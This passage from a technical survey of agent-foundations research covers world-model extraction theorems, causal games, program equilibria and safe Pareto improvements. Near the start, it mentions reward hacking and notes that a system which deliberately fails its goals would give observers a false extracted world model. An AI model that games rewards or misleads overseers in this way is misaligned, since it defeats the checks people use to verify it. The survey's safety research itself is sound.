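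### How far safety motivated the theorems

Neither paper presents safety as its main purpose. The 2024 paper's abstract mentions transfer learning and causal inference, and the paper discusses safety mostly in one paragraph about methods that define intent, harm or deception in causal terms. The 2025 paper's abstract lists developing safe and general agents among the theorem's consequences. The stronger reason to call both results safety-motivated is the wider research programme of Everitt and his collaborators.

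Some approaches to safe AI need an accurate model of the world to check a system's planned actions, but people may build capable systems before they can build such a model. The 2025 paper does propose a use in safety here, which is to extract the model from the system itself. The extracted model would become more accurate as the system got better at long tasks, which is also when Richens and colleagues expect problems such as reward hacking, where a system collects reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

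This proposal depends on the system trying to achieve every goal it receives. A robot that deliberately pressed the wrong button would give the observer a false model, and the theorem would not apply because the robot would fail more often than the theorem assumes. The procedure also estimates one transition at a time, which is feasible with 20 states but not in most real environments. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

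### Extensions and reception

The 2024 paper appeared at ICLR and the 2025 paper at ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Mainstream AI researchers have therefore accepted this work, as they did the AAAI papers.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment's state and to agents that sometimes choose at random. The original theorem covered neither case, although real environments are often partly hidden and randomised policies are common in reinforcement learning.

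For randomised agents, the observer looks at which button the robot is more likely to press. The failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that tossed a fair coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot at each of these two-way choices, yet its behaviour would reveal nothing about the gate. Below that limit, the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of pulls, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 pulls and a failure rate of 10%, the bound for the gate is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a robot that never randomises.

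Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must master. In the original proof, an enormous number of sequences of successes and failures can satisfy the goal of at most 30 openings in 100 pulls. The new version needs only goals that offer a choice of two sequences, and its error shrinks almost in proportion to depth. The result is new and substantial, and it builds on the 2025 theorem. But Cifuentes works at Dovetail Research, which studies the theory of agents for AI safety, so the result does not show the theorem being used outside AI safety.

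Another extension concerns the 2024 theorem's assumption that the decision affects utility only directly. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that they could remove it. Judging by its title, the later paper *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* covers the case they had excluded, where the decision affects utility through other variables.

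*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites that extension, the 2024 theorem and *Agent Incentives*. It studies an agent that sees only part of its environment and doesn't know which intervention has changed it. The agent keeps track of how likely each state and each change is, and the paper proves that a standard family of planning methods still applies. The paper starts with a causal model and uses it to plan, whereas Richens and Everitt derive the model from good decisions. The citations show that planning researchers knew of the theorem, but not that they used it.

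In 2022 Carey's supervisor Robin Evans, with Jake Fawkes and Dino Sejdinovic, questioned whether causal approaches to fairness are practical, because the causal models they require are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, and that we can extract it. This reply works only for an agent that copes with every relevant intervention. A university with an ordinary grade predictor has no such agent, so it would still have to find the causal graph another way.

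## Causal games and equilibrium refinements

The theorems so far concern a single agent whose environment follows fixed rules. Other agents are harder to model because they may revise their plans when they learn that something has changed. A group based mainly at Oxford therefore extended causal influence diagrams to games. They wanted to analyse incentives in AI systems with several agents, so their results count as safety-motivated. The diagrams they started from were designed to solve large games faster.

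### Which decisions depend on each other

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) represents games as graphs with decision and utility nodes for each player. In an early version of the paper, Koller and Milch wrote that the computation needed to find equilibria in large games had limited the practical use of game theory. They wanted to split a large game into smaller ones, which required knowing which decisions depend on each other.

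A decision *D*′ is strategically relevant to another decision *D* if a player needs to know the rule behind *D*′ to make *D* well. To test for this, the rule is drawn as an extra parent of *D*′. *D*′ is relevant to *D* if that parent is d-connected to a utility that *D* can affect, given *D* and the observations available at *D*. In a game, only the utilities of the player who makes *D* count. The solubility condition in van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem is based on the same test.

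In the bakery game from the background section, the baker sees whether the newcomer has opened. This blocks every path from the newcomer's rule to his profit, so he can choose well without knowing her rule. She chooses first, and her profit depends on how he will react, so his rule is relevant to her. The game can therefore be solved backwards, starting with the baker.

Some games have no such starting point. Suppose a firm can see whether an applicant has a degree but not whether he is hard-working. The firm wants to know which kind of person chooses to study, and the applicant wants to know whom the firm hires. Each decision is relevant to the other, so they have to be solved together.

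Koller and Milch (2001) had already proved in a conference paper with the same title that the test is sound and complete. They also showed that splitting games this way can save a lot of computation.

### Subgames and two refinements

Koller and Milch looked for Nash equilibria, but a game can have several, including some that rest on empty threats. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) brought two standard refinements to these diagrams. Reinhard Selten had introduced both for game trees, in 1965 and 1975.

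The first refinement uses subgames, which are parts of a game that players can solve without looking at the rest. In a diagram, a set of variables forms a subgame if it meets two conditions:

- It contains every variable whose probabilities or decision rule could affect the best choice at one of its decisions.
- It contains every variable on a directed path between two of its members.

Each way of fixing the variables outside the set gives a separate subgame. The players' strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that play could reach.

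Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, illustrate both refinements with two warehouse robots. The first fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. Moving quickly earns more but sometimes breaks things. The second sees how the first is moving and decides whether to patrol. On patrol it can repair breakages, but it costs energy and may get in the first robot's way. Their average payoffs are as follows, with the first robot's payoff given first:

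| | Second robot patrols | Second robot doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second plans to patrol whatever the first does. The threat to patrol after a slow move is empty, because the second robot would then get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling. Subgame perfection requires the second robot to patrol only after a quick move. The first robot then gets 2 at either speed, so it can move quickly or slowly in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

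Trembling-hand perfection selects one of them by allowing for mistakes. If the second robot occasionally fails to patrol after a quick move, the first gets 4 instead of 2. If it occasionally patrols after a slow move, the first gets 1 instead of 2. Moving quickly is therefore better however rare the mistakes are. Formally, we require every player to take every available action with at least some small probability, and find a Nash equilibrium of this altered game. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria as the required probabilities shrink to zero.

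### What a game tree can hide

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, with a separate path for every sequence of events. An information set is a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart. A subgame consists of a node and everything after it, provided that no information set lies partly inside and partly outside the subgame.

We turn a diagram into a tree by listing the variables with causes before effects and branching on each in turn. The tree can therefore be exponentially larger than the diagram. We need to branch only on the decisions and what the players observe when they make them, which reduces the warehouse tree from eight endpoints to four.

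Converting a game tree into a causal game requires knowledge that the tree does not contain. In the job market example, the tree has one node where a hard-working person decides whether to study and another where a lazy person does. Someone has to recognise that both nodes represent the same variable before merging them.

Hammond and colleagues proved that these conversions preserve Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, but the diagram can have more subgames, so subgame perfection can be stricter in the diagram.

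A variation on the job market shows how this happens. Suppose the firm cares only about degrees, with a payoff of 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring anyone else and 0 for rejecting an applicant. If the firm plans to reject everybody, nobody studies, so the firm never has to turn away a graduate it would like to hire. This is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect in the tree, because the firm cannot tell hard-working graduates from lazy ones. The nodes for the two types of graduate are therefore in the same information set, and no subgame can start at either of them.

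The diagram has no arrow from the applicant's temperament to the firm's profit, so once we know whether he has a degree, knowing his temperament doesn't help us predict that profit. The decision whether to hire a graduate is therefore a subgame of its own. The firm has to hire in this subgame, which rules out its empty threat not to hire graduates.

Trembling-hand perfection would also have ruled out this threat in the game tree. If applicants sometimes studied by mistake, the firm would lose money by rejecting them. Game theorists can therefore exclude such equilibria without the extra subgames, but the subgames make a simple refinement more effective and divide the game into smaller problems.

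Trees are still better for some games. If one move ends the game and another leads to many more moves, a tree shows the difference immediately, whereas a causal diagram has to include all the later variables even for the short path.

### Solving games with PyCID

In 2021 Hammond and colleagues noted that plenty of software existed for game trees but none for multi-agent influence diagrams. The group's open-source Python library, PyCID, filled this gap. Fox and colleagues presented it at that year's Python in Science Conference.

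PyCID solves the smallest subgames first. If a subgame has only one unsolved decision, PyCID finds the best choice for each situation the player might face. If several decisions depend on each other, it converts that part of the game into a tree and passes it to Gambit, an established program for solving games. It then treats the solved decisions as chance variables and moves on to the next larger subgame. By repeating this, it can find every subgame perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises.

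Splitting a game into smaller parts saves time because Gambit receives several small trees instead of one large one. If every decision in a game depends on every other, the game has no smaller parts and the method saves no time. PyCID can also search a diagram for four reasoning patterns that Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal described in 2007, each of which gives a player a reason to care about a decision.

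### Players who forget

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed policies, in which each player randomly chooses a complete plan before the game starts. The equilibria in these diagrams usually involve behavioural policies, in which a player randomises separately at each decision. The two kinds of policy are equally powerful for a player who remembers everything, but not for one who forgets.

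Suppose a child hides a left shoe and then a right shoe, each in one of two cupboards. She forgets where she put the left shoe before she hides the right one. Her brother then searches one cupboard. She wins if both shoes are in the other cupboard, and otherwise he wins.

She can win at least half the time, whatever odds he uses, by putting both shoes in the cupboard he is less likely to search. But if she chooses a cupboard for each shoe separately, he can keep her from winning more than a quarter of the time. In an equilibrium both would be playing their best replies, so she would have to win at least half the time and at most a quarter of the time. This is impossible, so the game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies. If she could toss one coin in advance and use it for both shoes, she would win half the time.

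Koller and Milch showed that an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if no player's own decisions depend on each other in a cycle, which is the solubility condition applied to each player separately. A 2023 paper by Fox and colleagues, presented at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, deals with imperfect recall in these diagrams.

### Decision rules as part of the causal model

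The arrows in a causal game represent causes, which they need not do in Koller and Milch's diagrams. This lets us ask what would happen if someone intervened, though the question is difficult to answer because players may respond to the intervention by choosing new strategies.

Hammond and colleagues represent this by giving every variable an extra parent, called its mechanism. A decision's mechanism is the rule the player follows, and any other variable's mechanism is the set of probabilities that govern it. Philip Dawid had drawn mechanism nodes in 2002 but had not studied how they depend on each other. In the 2023 paper, arrows between mechanisms show what a player takes into account when choosing a rule. In the job market, the firm's hiring rule depends on the proportion of applicants who are hard-working and on their rule for deciding whether to study. The applicants' rule depends in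 turn on the hiring rule, so the arrows can form a cycle.

Causal games relax the usual assumption in causal inference that altering one mechanism leaves the others as they were. In a hiring game, for example, if fewer applicants are hard-working, the firm may change whom it hires even though nobody has interfered with its hiring process.

A rationality relation specifies which rules a player might choose, given the other mechanisms. It can require a best response or allow choices that are good enough. Several rules may be equally good, so the relation can permit more than one. A question about what would happen then has one answer for each equilibrium, and a researcher can check whether a conclusion holds in all of them.

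Hammond and colleagues extended Koller and Milch's test to show which mechanisms matter under a given rationality relation. For example, if every applicant is hard-working, a best response can include any choice for lazy applicants, because that part of the applicants' rule never affects anyone's payoff. If some applicants are lazy, a best response can't include just any choice for them. The proportion of hard-working applicants is therefore relevant to the applicants' rule when the rule only has to be a best response. It is irrelevant under subgame perfection, which requires the rule to be good for both kinds of applicant, however rare they are.

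### Questions about a job market

Hammond and colleagues' running example is a job market based on a 1973 model by Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. A job raises his payoff by 5, and a degree lowers it by 1 if he is hard-working and by 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. It therefore prefers to hire anyone who is hard-working with probability above 1/3.

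If both sides play best responses, there are three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who studies | Chance of an offer with a degree | Chance of an offer without one | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody | 1 | At most 3/5 | 3.5 |

Suppose we learn that the worker went to university and want to predict his expected payoff. His going to university rules out the equilibrium where nobody studies, but the answer still depends on which of the other two is played. If half of the hard-working workers study and nobody else does, he must be hard-working, so he gets 5 − 1 = 4. If everybody studies, a degree costs 1.5 on average, so his expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

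Now suppose someone intervenes by sending the worker to university whatever his temperament, without the firm knowing. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention because it happens after the players have chosen their rules, so the firm's hiring rule stays the same. In the second and third equilibria, the worker gets a job and his payoff averages 3.5. The prediction for the second equilibrium was 4 because only hard-working workers choose university there, but when the worker is forced to go, his degree is no evidence of his temperament.

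In the first equilibrium the firm never expects to see a graduate, so its rule for graduates could be anything. The worker averages 3.5 if the firm would hire all graduates and −1.5 if it would reject them all. Hammond and colleagues give only these two values, but every value between them is also possible, since the firm could hire graduates with any probability. Neither refinement narrows this range, because the game has no smaller subgames and whether the firm should hire someone who studied by mistake depends on which kind of worker makes that mistake more often.

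A pre-policy intervention is one that the players know about before they choose their rules. To model one, we change the mechanism instead of the decision. Suppose a lottery sends half of workers to university, and the firm knows this. A degree then gives no information about temperament, so the firm's best rule is to hire everybody. The worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25. If the firm had known that the worker in the previous example would be sent to university, it would have hired him, and the answer would have been 3.5.

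As a counterfactual, we can ask what a worker who did not go to university would have got if he had gone. We first use the fact that he didn't go to update our beliefs about his temperament, then change his decision and work out his payoff. Since he didn't go, the equilibrium where everybody studies is impossible. In the second equilibrium, a third of the workers who don't study are hard-working. A degree would have cost workers who don't study 5/3 on average, so he would have got about 3.33. In the first equilibrium nobody studies, so we learn nothing about his temperament, and the answer again ranges from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give the single value 3.5, which is correct only if nobody studies and the firm would hire every graduate.

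### Two difficulties with counterfactuals

Randomised decisions complicate counterfactuals further. A firm that hires half its applicants could toss a coin and hire on heads, whether or not the applicant has a degree. It could instead hire graduates on heads and everyone else on tails. Both methods produce the same hiring figures. But if an applicant without a degree was rejected, having a degree would have made no difference under the first method and would have got him hired under the second. Hammond and colleagues assume by default that the firm's random choices in different situations are independent, so they would say he had an even chance of being hired with a degree.

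The other difficulty is deciding which equilibrium the players would have reached in the imagined world. If an intervention is secret, the players keep their old rules. If they know about it, then in the 2023 paper they normally all choose again, even when an observation has told us which rule one of them was using. An alternative in the appendix, which keeps every rule that the intervention could not have affected, uses more of what we know but is harder to compute.

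Game trees can answer some of these questions too. Their main limitation is that they put all events in a fixed order, so an intervention cannot make a variable depend on later events in the tree. The answer to a counterfactual question can also change if we redraw the same game as a different tree, unless all randomness comes at the beginning.

### An example from insurance

Hammond and colleagues also applied a causal game to a question from economics. British home insurers used to charge new customers less than renewing ones, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban this. The model has two firms, the first of which starts with 60% of customers. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer. Switching firms costs a customer £38, and 28% of customers never switch.

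Before the ban, the firms charge new customers £206 and renewing ones £244. The ban is a pre-policy intervention on their pricing rules because the firms know about it when they set prices. Hammond and colleagues report that under the ban the first firm charges £288 and the second £250, which leaves customers about £29 worse off on average. They explain that a firm with many customers who won't switch gains more from charging them a high price than from competing for new ones.

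However, these prices are not an equilibrium of the model as described, because one of the firms would want to change its price. For customers of the first firm who are willing to switch, £250 plus the £38 switching cost equals the £288 they already pay. If they stay, the second firm sells only to its own customers, and it could charge them almost £296 without losing any. If they leave, the first firm could keep them by charging £287. The example shows how to express a regulator's question as a causal game, but its numerical predictions are unreliable.

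The group's main goal, extending the single-agent incentive criteria to games, was still future work in 2023. The value of information shows why this is hard. A single decision-maker can ignore unhelpful information, so its value is never negative. In a game, having information can leave a player worse off if other players know she has it. For example, buyers may distrust a car owner if they know she had her car inspected and now wants to sell it.

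### Who took up causal games

Koller and Milch's diagrams reached other fields before safety researchers began to extend them. Their 2003 article, *Multi-agent influence diagrams for representing and solving games*, appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal. MaRDI's database of mathematical research lists works citing it on airport security, hypothesis testing against adversaries, and games whose players gain from acting alike. The citations don't show whether those works used the diagrams.

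The 2021 paper was published at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and the 2023 paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Specialists in multi-agent systems therefore accepted the extensions, and Michael Wooldridge, himself a specialist in the field, co-wrote both papers. Publication in these computer science venues is weaker evidence that economists or game theorists accept them.

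Some later work came from the same group. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, removed the restriction that either all players know about an intervention or none do. A government could now tell workers about a grant for students without telling the firm, for example. Mishra and colleagues build every intervention from four operations:

- fixing how a variable depends on others
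- fixing a mechanism
- adding a variable
- removing a variable

The paper proves that each of the four operations is a valid intervention and that every valid intervention can be broken down into them. The second result is less surprising than the completeness theorems for incentives, because a researcher who can add and remove variables can already rebuild most of a model. The paper applies the theory to taxes and rewards, and to players who gain an advantage by committing to a strategy before the game begins.

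Mishra and colleagues also list earlier uses of causal games and their single-agent version, but the list is weak evidence of use by outsiders. Several entries, such as the work by Ashurst and by Farquhar, concern single agents. Pfeffer and Gal's 2007 paper is much older than causal games. Kenton and colleagues wrote a listed 2023 paper on identifying agents from data, and Zac Kenton appears in the acknowledgements of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*.

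Other researchers combined causality with games for their own reasons. In 2019 Mauricio Gonzalez-Soto and two colleagues proposed a different kind of causal game and a causal Nash equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues describe this as essentially a Bayesian game (a game whose players are uncertain about relevant facts) in which an unknown causal model determines the outcomes, and they consider it simpler and more restricted than their own framework. They consider their framework more similar to settable systems, an earlier framework that covers optimisation, equilibrium and learning. Settable systems specify exactly how agents choose among equally good options, whereas Hammond and colleagues' causal games leave all the possible equilibria open.

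Gonzalez-Soto later co-wrote a guide that draws on the rival framework of Hammond and colleagues. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), by researchers at Leiden University, the Hague Centre of Strategic Studies and Tecnológico de Monterrey, is for people who model policy problems. It follows Hammond and colleagues' definition of a game tree and cites their 2023 paper as an example of how to study interventions where players act strategically.

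The running example is deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate if an adversary attacks, and it may be committed to this threat or bluffing. If the adversary attacks a committed country, both lose 1,000. The adversary gains 1 if it attacks a bluffing country and loses 1 if it holds back against a committed one. If the adversary can see whether the threat is genuine, then in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the country commits and the adversary attacks only if the country is bluffing. This part of the guide needs only Selten's original refinement for game trees.

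The guide is better evidence of outside interest than a passing citation, because researchers from other institutions thought the framework worth explaining to practitioners. But it is closer to a survey than to outside use, since it aims to clarify existing models rather than derive new results. Vonk and colleagues say practical applications of causal game theory remain limited. They point to studies in which researchers avoided causal and game-theoretic models because the models were hard to understand and implement. Vonk and colleagues expect a combination of the two to be even harder.

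## Games between programs and delegated agents

Players in a causal game can observe each other's moves but usually have to guess the rules behind them, whereas a computer program can read another program's rule directly. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of submitting programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different one.

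Tennenholtz was interested in internet commerce, where programs such as eBay's automatic bidders had begun to act for their users. He wanted economic theory to account for the ability of such programs to read each other's code. About ten years later, safety researchers took up his idea and tried to make it less fragile.

### Programs that compare source code

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

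Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. Any combination of strategies is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least her threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to. The players reach it by all submitting the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each possible deviator. The threat point in our example is 1, so very unequal agreements are possible. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, they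 get 1.8 and 3.8 respectively, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

All these equilibria require the players to submit exactly the same text. Both programs defect if one has an extra space, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Players who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, but two companies that build complicated systems years apart would have little chance of matching by accident.

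### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

It is hard to see what two FairBots would do. Each seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both to search in vain and defect. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The argument is short:

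1. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. A proof of *P* would give each program the proof it is looking for, and both would then cooperate. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so one can prove it within arithmetic.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
5. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

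Löb's theorem is surprising because step 3 looks harmless. We would like to say that if a statement is provable, then it is true. The theorem shows that arithmetic can prove this implication only for statements it can already prove.

The argument works equally well with the two moves swapped. Two programs that each defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. The programmer therefore has to choose the right statement for the program to try to prove.

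FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with versions that use somewhat different axioms. As long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns it 3 when defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues think this is a serious fault, because much of the world behaves like an unconditional cooperator. For example, a cold virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, and that gives us no reason to cooperate with it.

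Their second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof it may assume that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. It needs the extra check. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program that acts only on what it can prove about an opponent's behaviour cannot do all three if it considers only how the opponent treats it.

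Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016), later published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, deals with programs that give up after proofs of a certain length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for a statement *p*(*k*) that depends on a number *k*. Suppose one can prove, for every *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then, if *f* grows fast enough, *p*(*k*) is provable for every sufficiently large *k*. If proofs are encoded efficiently, it is enough for *f* to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*.

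Two FairBots with a high enough limit therefore cooperate. Two differently written programs with different limits also cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

Barasz and colleagues presented their paper as a contribution to decision theory and made no safety argument in it, although they began the work at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Critch, who also worked at MIRI, said that the long-term deployment of advanced AI should be robust and beneficial, and that researchers should study such interactions before they occur. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risks, supported his research.

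Neither paper shows that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that perfect exchange of source code is an artificial assumption. It is also far harder to prove anything useful about the behaviour of a large neural network than about that of a five-line program.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also determine its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. The obvious program simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018, *Theory and Decision*) solved this by adding a small random chance of stopping. With probability ε, the program cooperates without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the move as before.

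If both players submit this program, each simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, a player's program leads to ten program runs on average, including its own. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower.

A player who always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates at random and 1 otherwise, for an average of

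5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than the 3 she would get by cooperating if ε is below one half. With ε = 0.1, she gets 1.4.

An opponent can do better than this by defecting only occasionally. The program copies a simulated move, so an opponent that randomises may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Suppose ε = 0.4 and the opponent cooperates five times in six. The program then cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9, and the opponent averages about 3.02. Checking every rate of cooperation shows that two copies of the program are in equilibrium only if ε is at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds, but for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 and occasional defection has no such advantage.

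The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld generalised this connection to any two-player game. He showed how to turn a strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move into a program for a single round, and proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy. For example, if an opponent can exploit the strategy only slightly, an opponent can exploit the program only slightly too.

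Programs that use proofs and programs that use simulations can also cooperate with each other, so players do not have to agree on one method. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves this for FairBot with another application of Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs a small change. The simulating program sometimes cooperates with an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot has to accept a proof that its opponent would defect against one with high probability instead of certainty.

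Simulation is harder with three players because each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more. The simulations may never end unless each program acts without simulating with a probability, ε, of at least one half. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, so that simulations at the same depth stop together. Using this shared randomness, they proved a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's.

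Without shared randomness, some of these equilibria disappear. Suppose Alice uses her own random numbers to defect rarely, and two other players can punish her only by acting together. One player's simulation may show Alice defecting while the other's shows her cooperating, so the two fail to coordinate. Cooper and colleagues give more complicated conditions for what players can achieve without shared randomness.

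In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist who visited his group's conference poster found it odd that nobody had defined robustness formally. Trembling-hand perfection specifies exactly which mistakes an equilibrium must survive, whereas the papers on robust programs give examples of harmless changes, such as extra spaces, and show that cooperation survives them.

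### Safe Pareto improvements

When a folk theorem allows many equilibria, it does not determine which one the players will reach, and some are very bad for everyone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example in which someone can either give Alice and Bob $5 each or let them play Chicken, a game in which both lose badly if neither gives way. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which game theory does not determine.

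In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes to a game that help the players without requiring a prediction of how it will be played. The players delegate the game to representatives they trust to play well, and by default they instruct these representatives to play the original game. A safe Pareto improvement is a different set of instructions that leaves no player worse off than under the default instructions, however the representatives would have played, and makes at least one possible outcome better.

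Suppose two landowners have a boundary dispute and each sends an agent. The agents can go to court or to arbitration, and in either place each can press the claim or compromise. The owners' payoffs are as follows:

| | In court | In arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | −5, −5 | −1, −1 |
| One presses, the other compromises | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both compromise | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If one agent goes to court while the other waits for arbitration, the first agent's owner gets 3 and the second's gets −6. Pressing in court is better than either option in arbitration, whatever the other agent does, so both go to court.

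The owners could instead order both agents to use arbitration but to act as if the payoffs were those in the court column. The agents then face the same strategic problem as before under different names. If they would both have pressed in court, they both press in arbitration, and each owner loses 1 instead of 5. Every other outcome is as good as before.

Telling the agents the true arbitration payoffs might leave their owners worse off. When disputes go to court, each agent presses with probability 1/6 in the equilibrium where both randomise, and the owners average 0.83. The loss from a clash is smaller in arbitration, so agents that know the true payoffs press half the time, and the owners average only 0.5. If the agents act as if the loss were still 5, they press with probability 1/6 and the owners average 0.94.

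This reasoning assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Such assumptions give an outcome correspondence, which links each outcome of the original game to the outcomes that could replace it in the new one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally defines a new game as a safe Pareto improvement if some correspondence never makes any player worse off and guarantees a strict improvement for at least one outcome that could occur. Researchers can also chain correspondences to compare two games through a third.

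Each landowner could still gain by secretly sending her agent to court. Program equilibrium can prevent this by letting each agent's instructions depend on the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 journal version of the paper includes a proof that uses program equilibria to implement safe Pareto improvements.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under specific assumptions about how the representatives play, which makes a fast general method unlikely. The match between court and arbitration is obvious in the landowners' game, but a game with dozens of options has an enormous number of ways to match one part with another.

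The idea of doing better by acting on altered preferences is older, and an appendix to the journal version discusses work on it by Amartya Sen in 1974 and Werner Raub in 1990. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper lists bargaining and smart contracts among its keywords. The safety motive is clearer in Oesterheld's interview, where he says that program games model what may happen when different parties deploy AI systems, and that the problem of choosing among equilibria motivates much of his work.

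### Forgetful players and self-locating belief

When one program simulates another, the simulated program's input may not show whether its move will count in the actual game. Philosophers call a belief about one's own position in the world, such as whether one is in a simulation, a self-locating belief. The same problem can arise for a player who forgets earlier parts of the game.

The standard example is the absentminded driver. He passes two identical exits on his way home and can't remember at the second whether he has passed the first. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². The best plan is *p* = 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

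Whether he still agrees with this plan when he reaches an exit depends on where he thinks he is. He always passes the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. If he weights each exit by how often he reaches it, he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he also uses causal decision theory, he considers only what his choice at this exit will cause. Driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, because continuing from the first exit is worth 2 if he follows the plan at the second. Leaving is also worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

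He could instead give each whole journey its original probability and divide that equally among the exits he reaches on it. He would then be at the first exit with probability 2/3. Driving on would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. If he always drove on for this reason, he would get only 1. However, this way of forming beliefs supports the plan under evidential decision theory, which treats his choice at one exit as evidence of his choice at the other.

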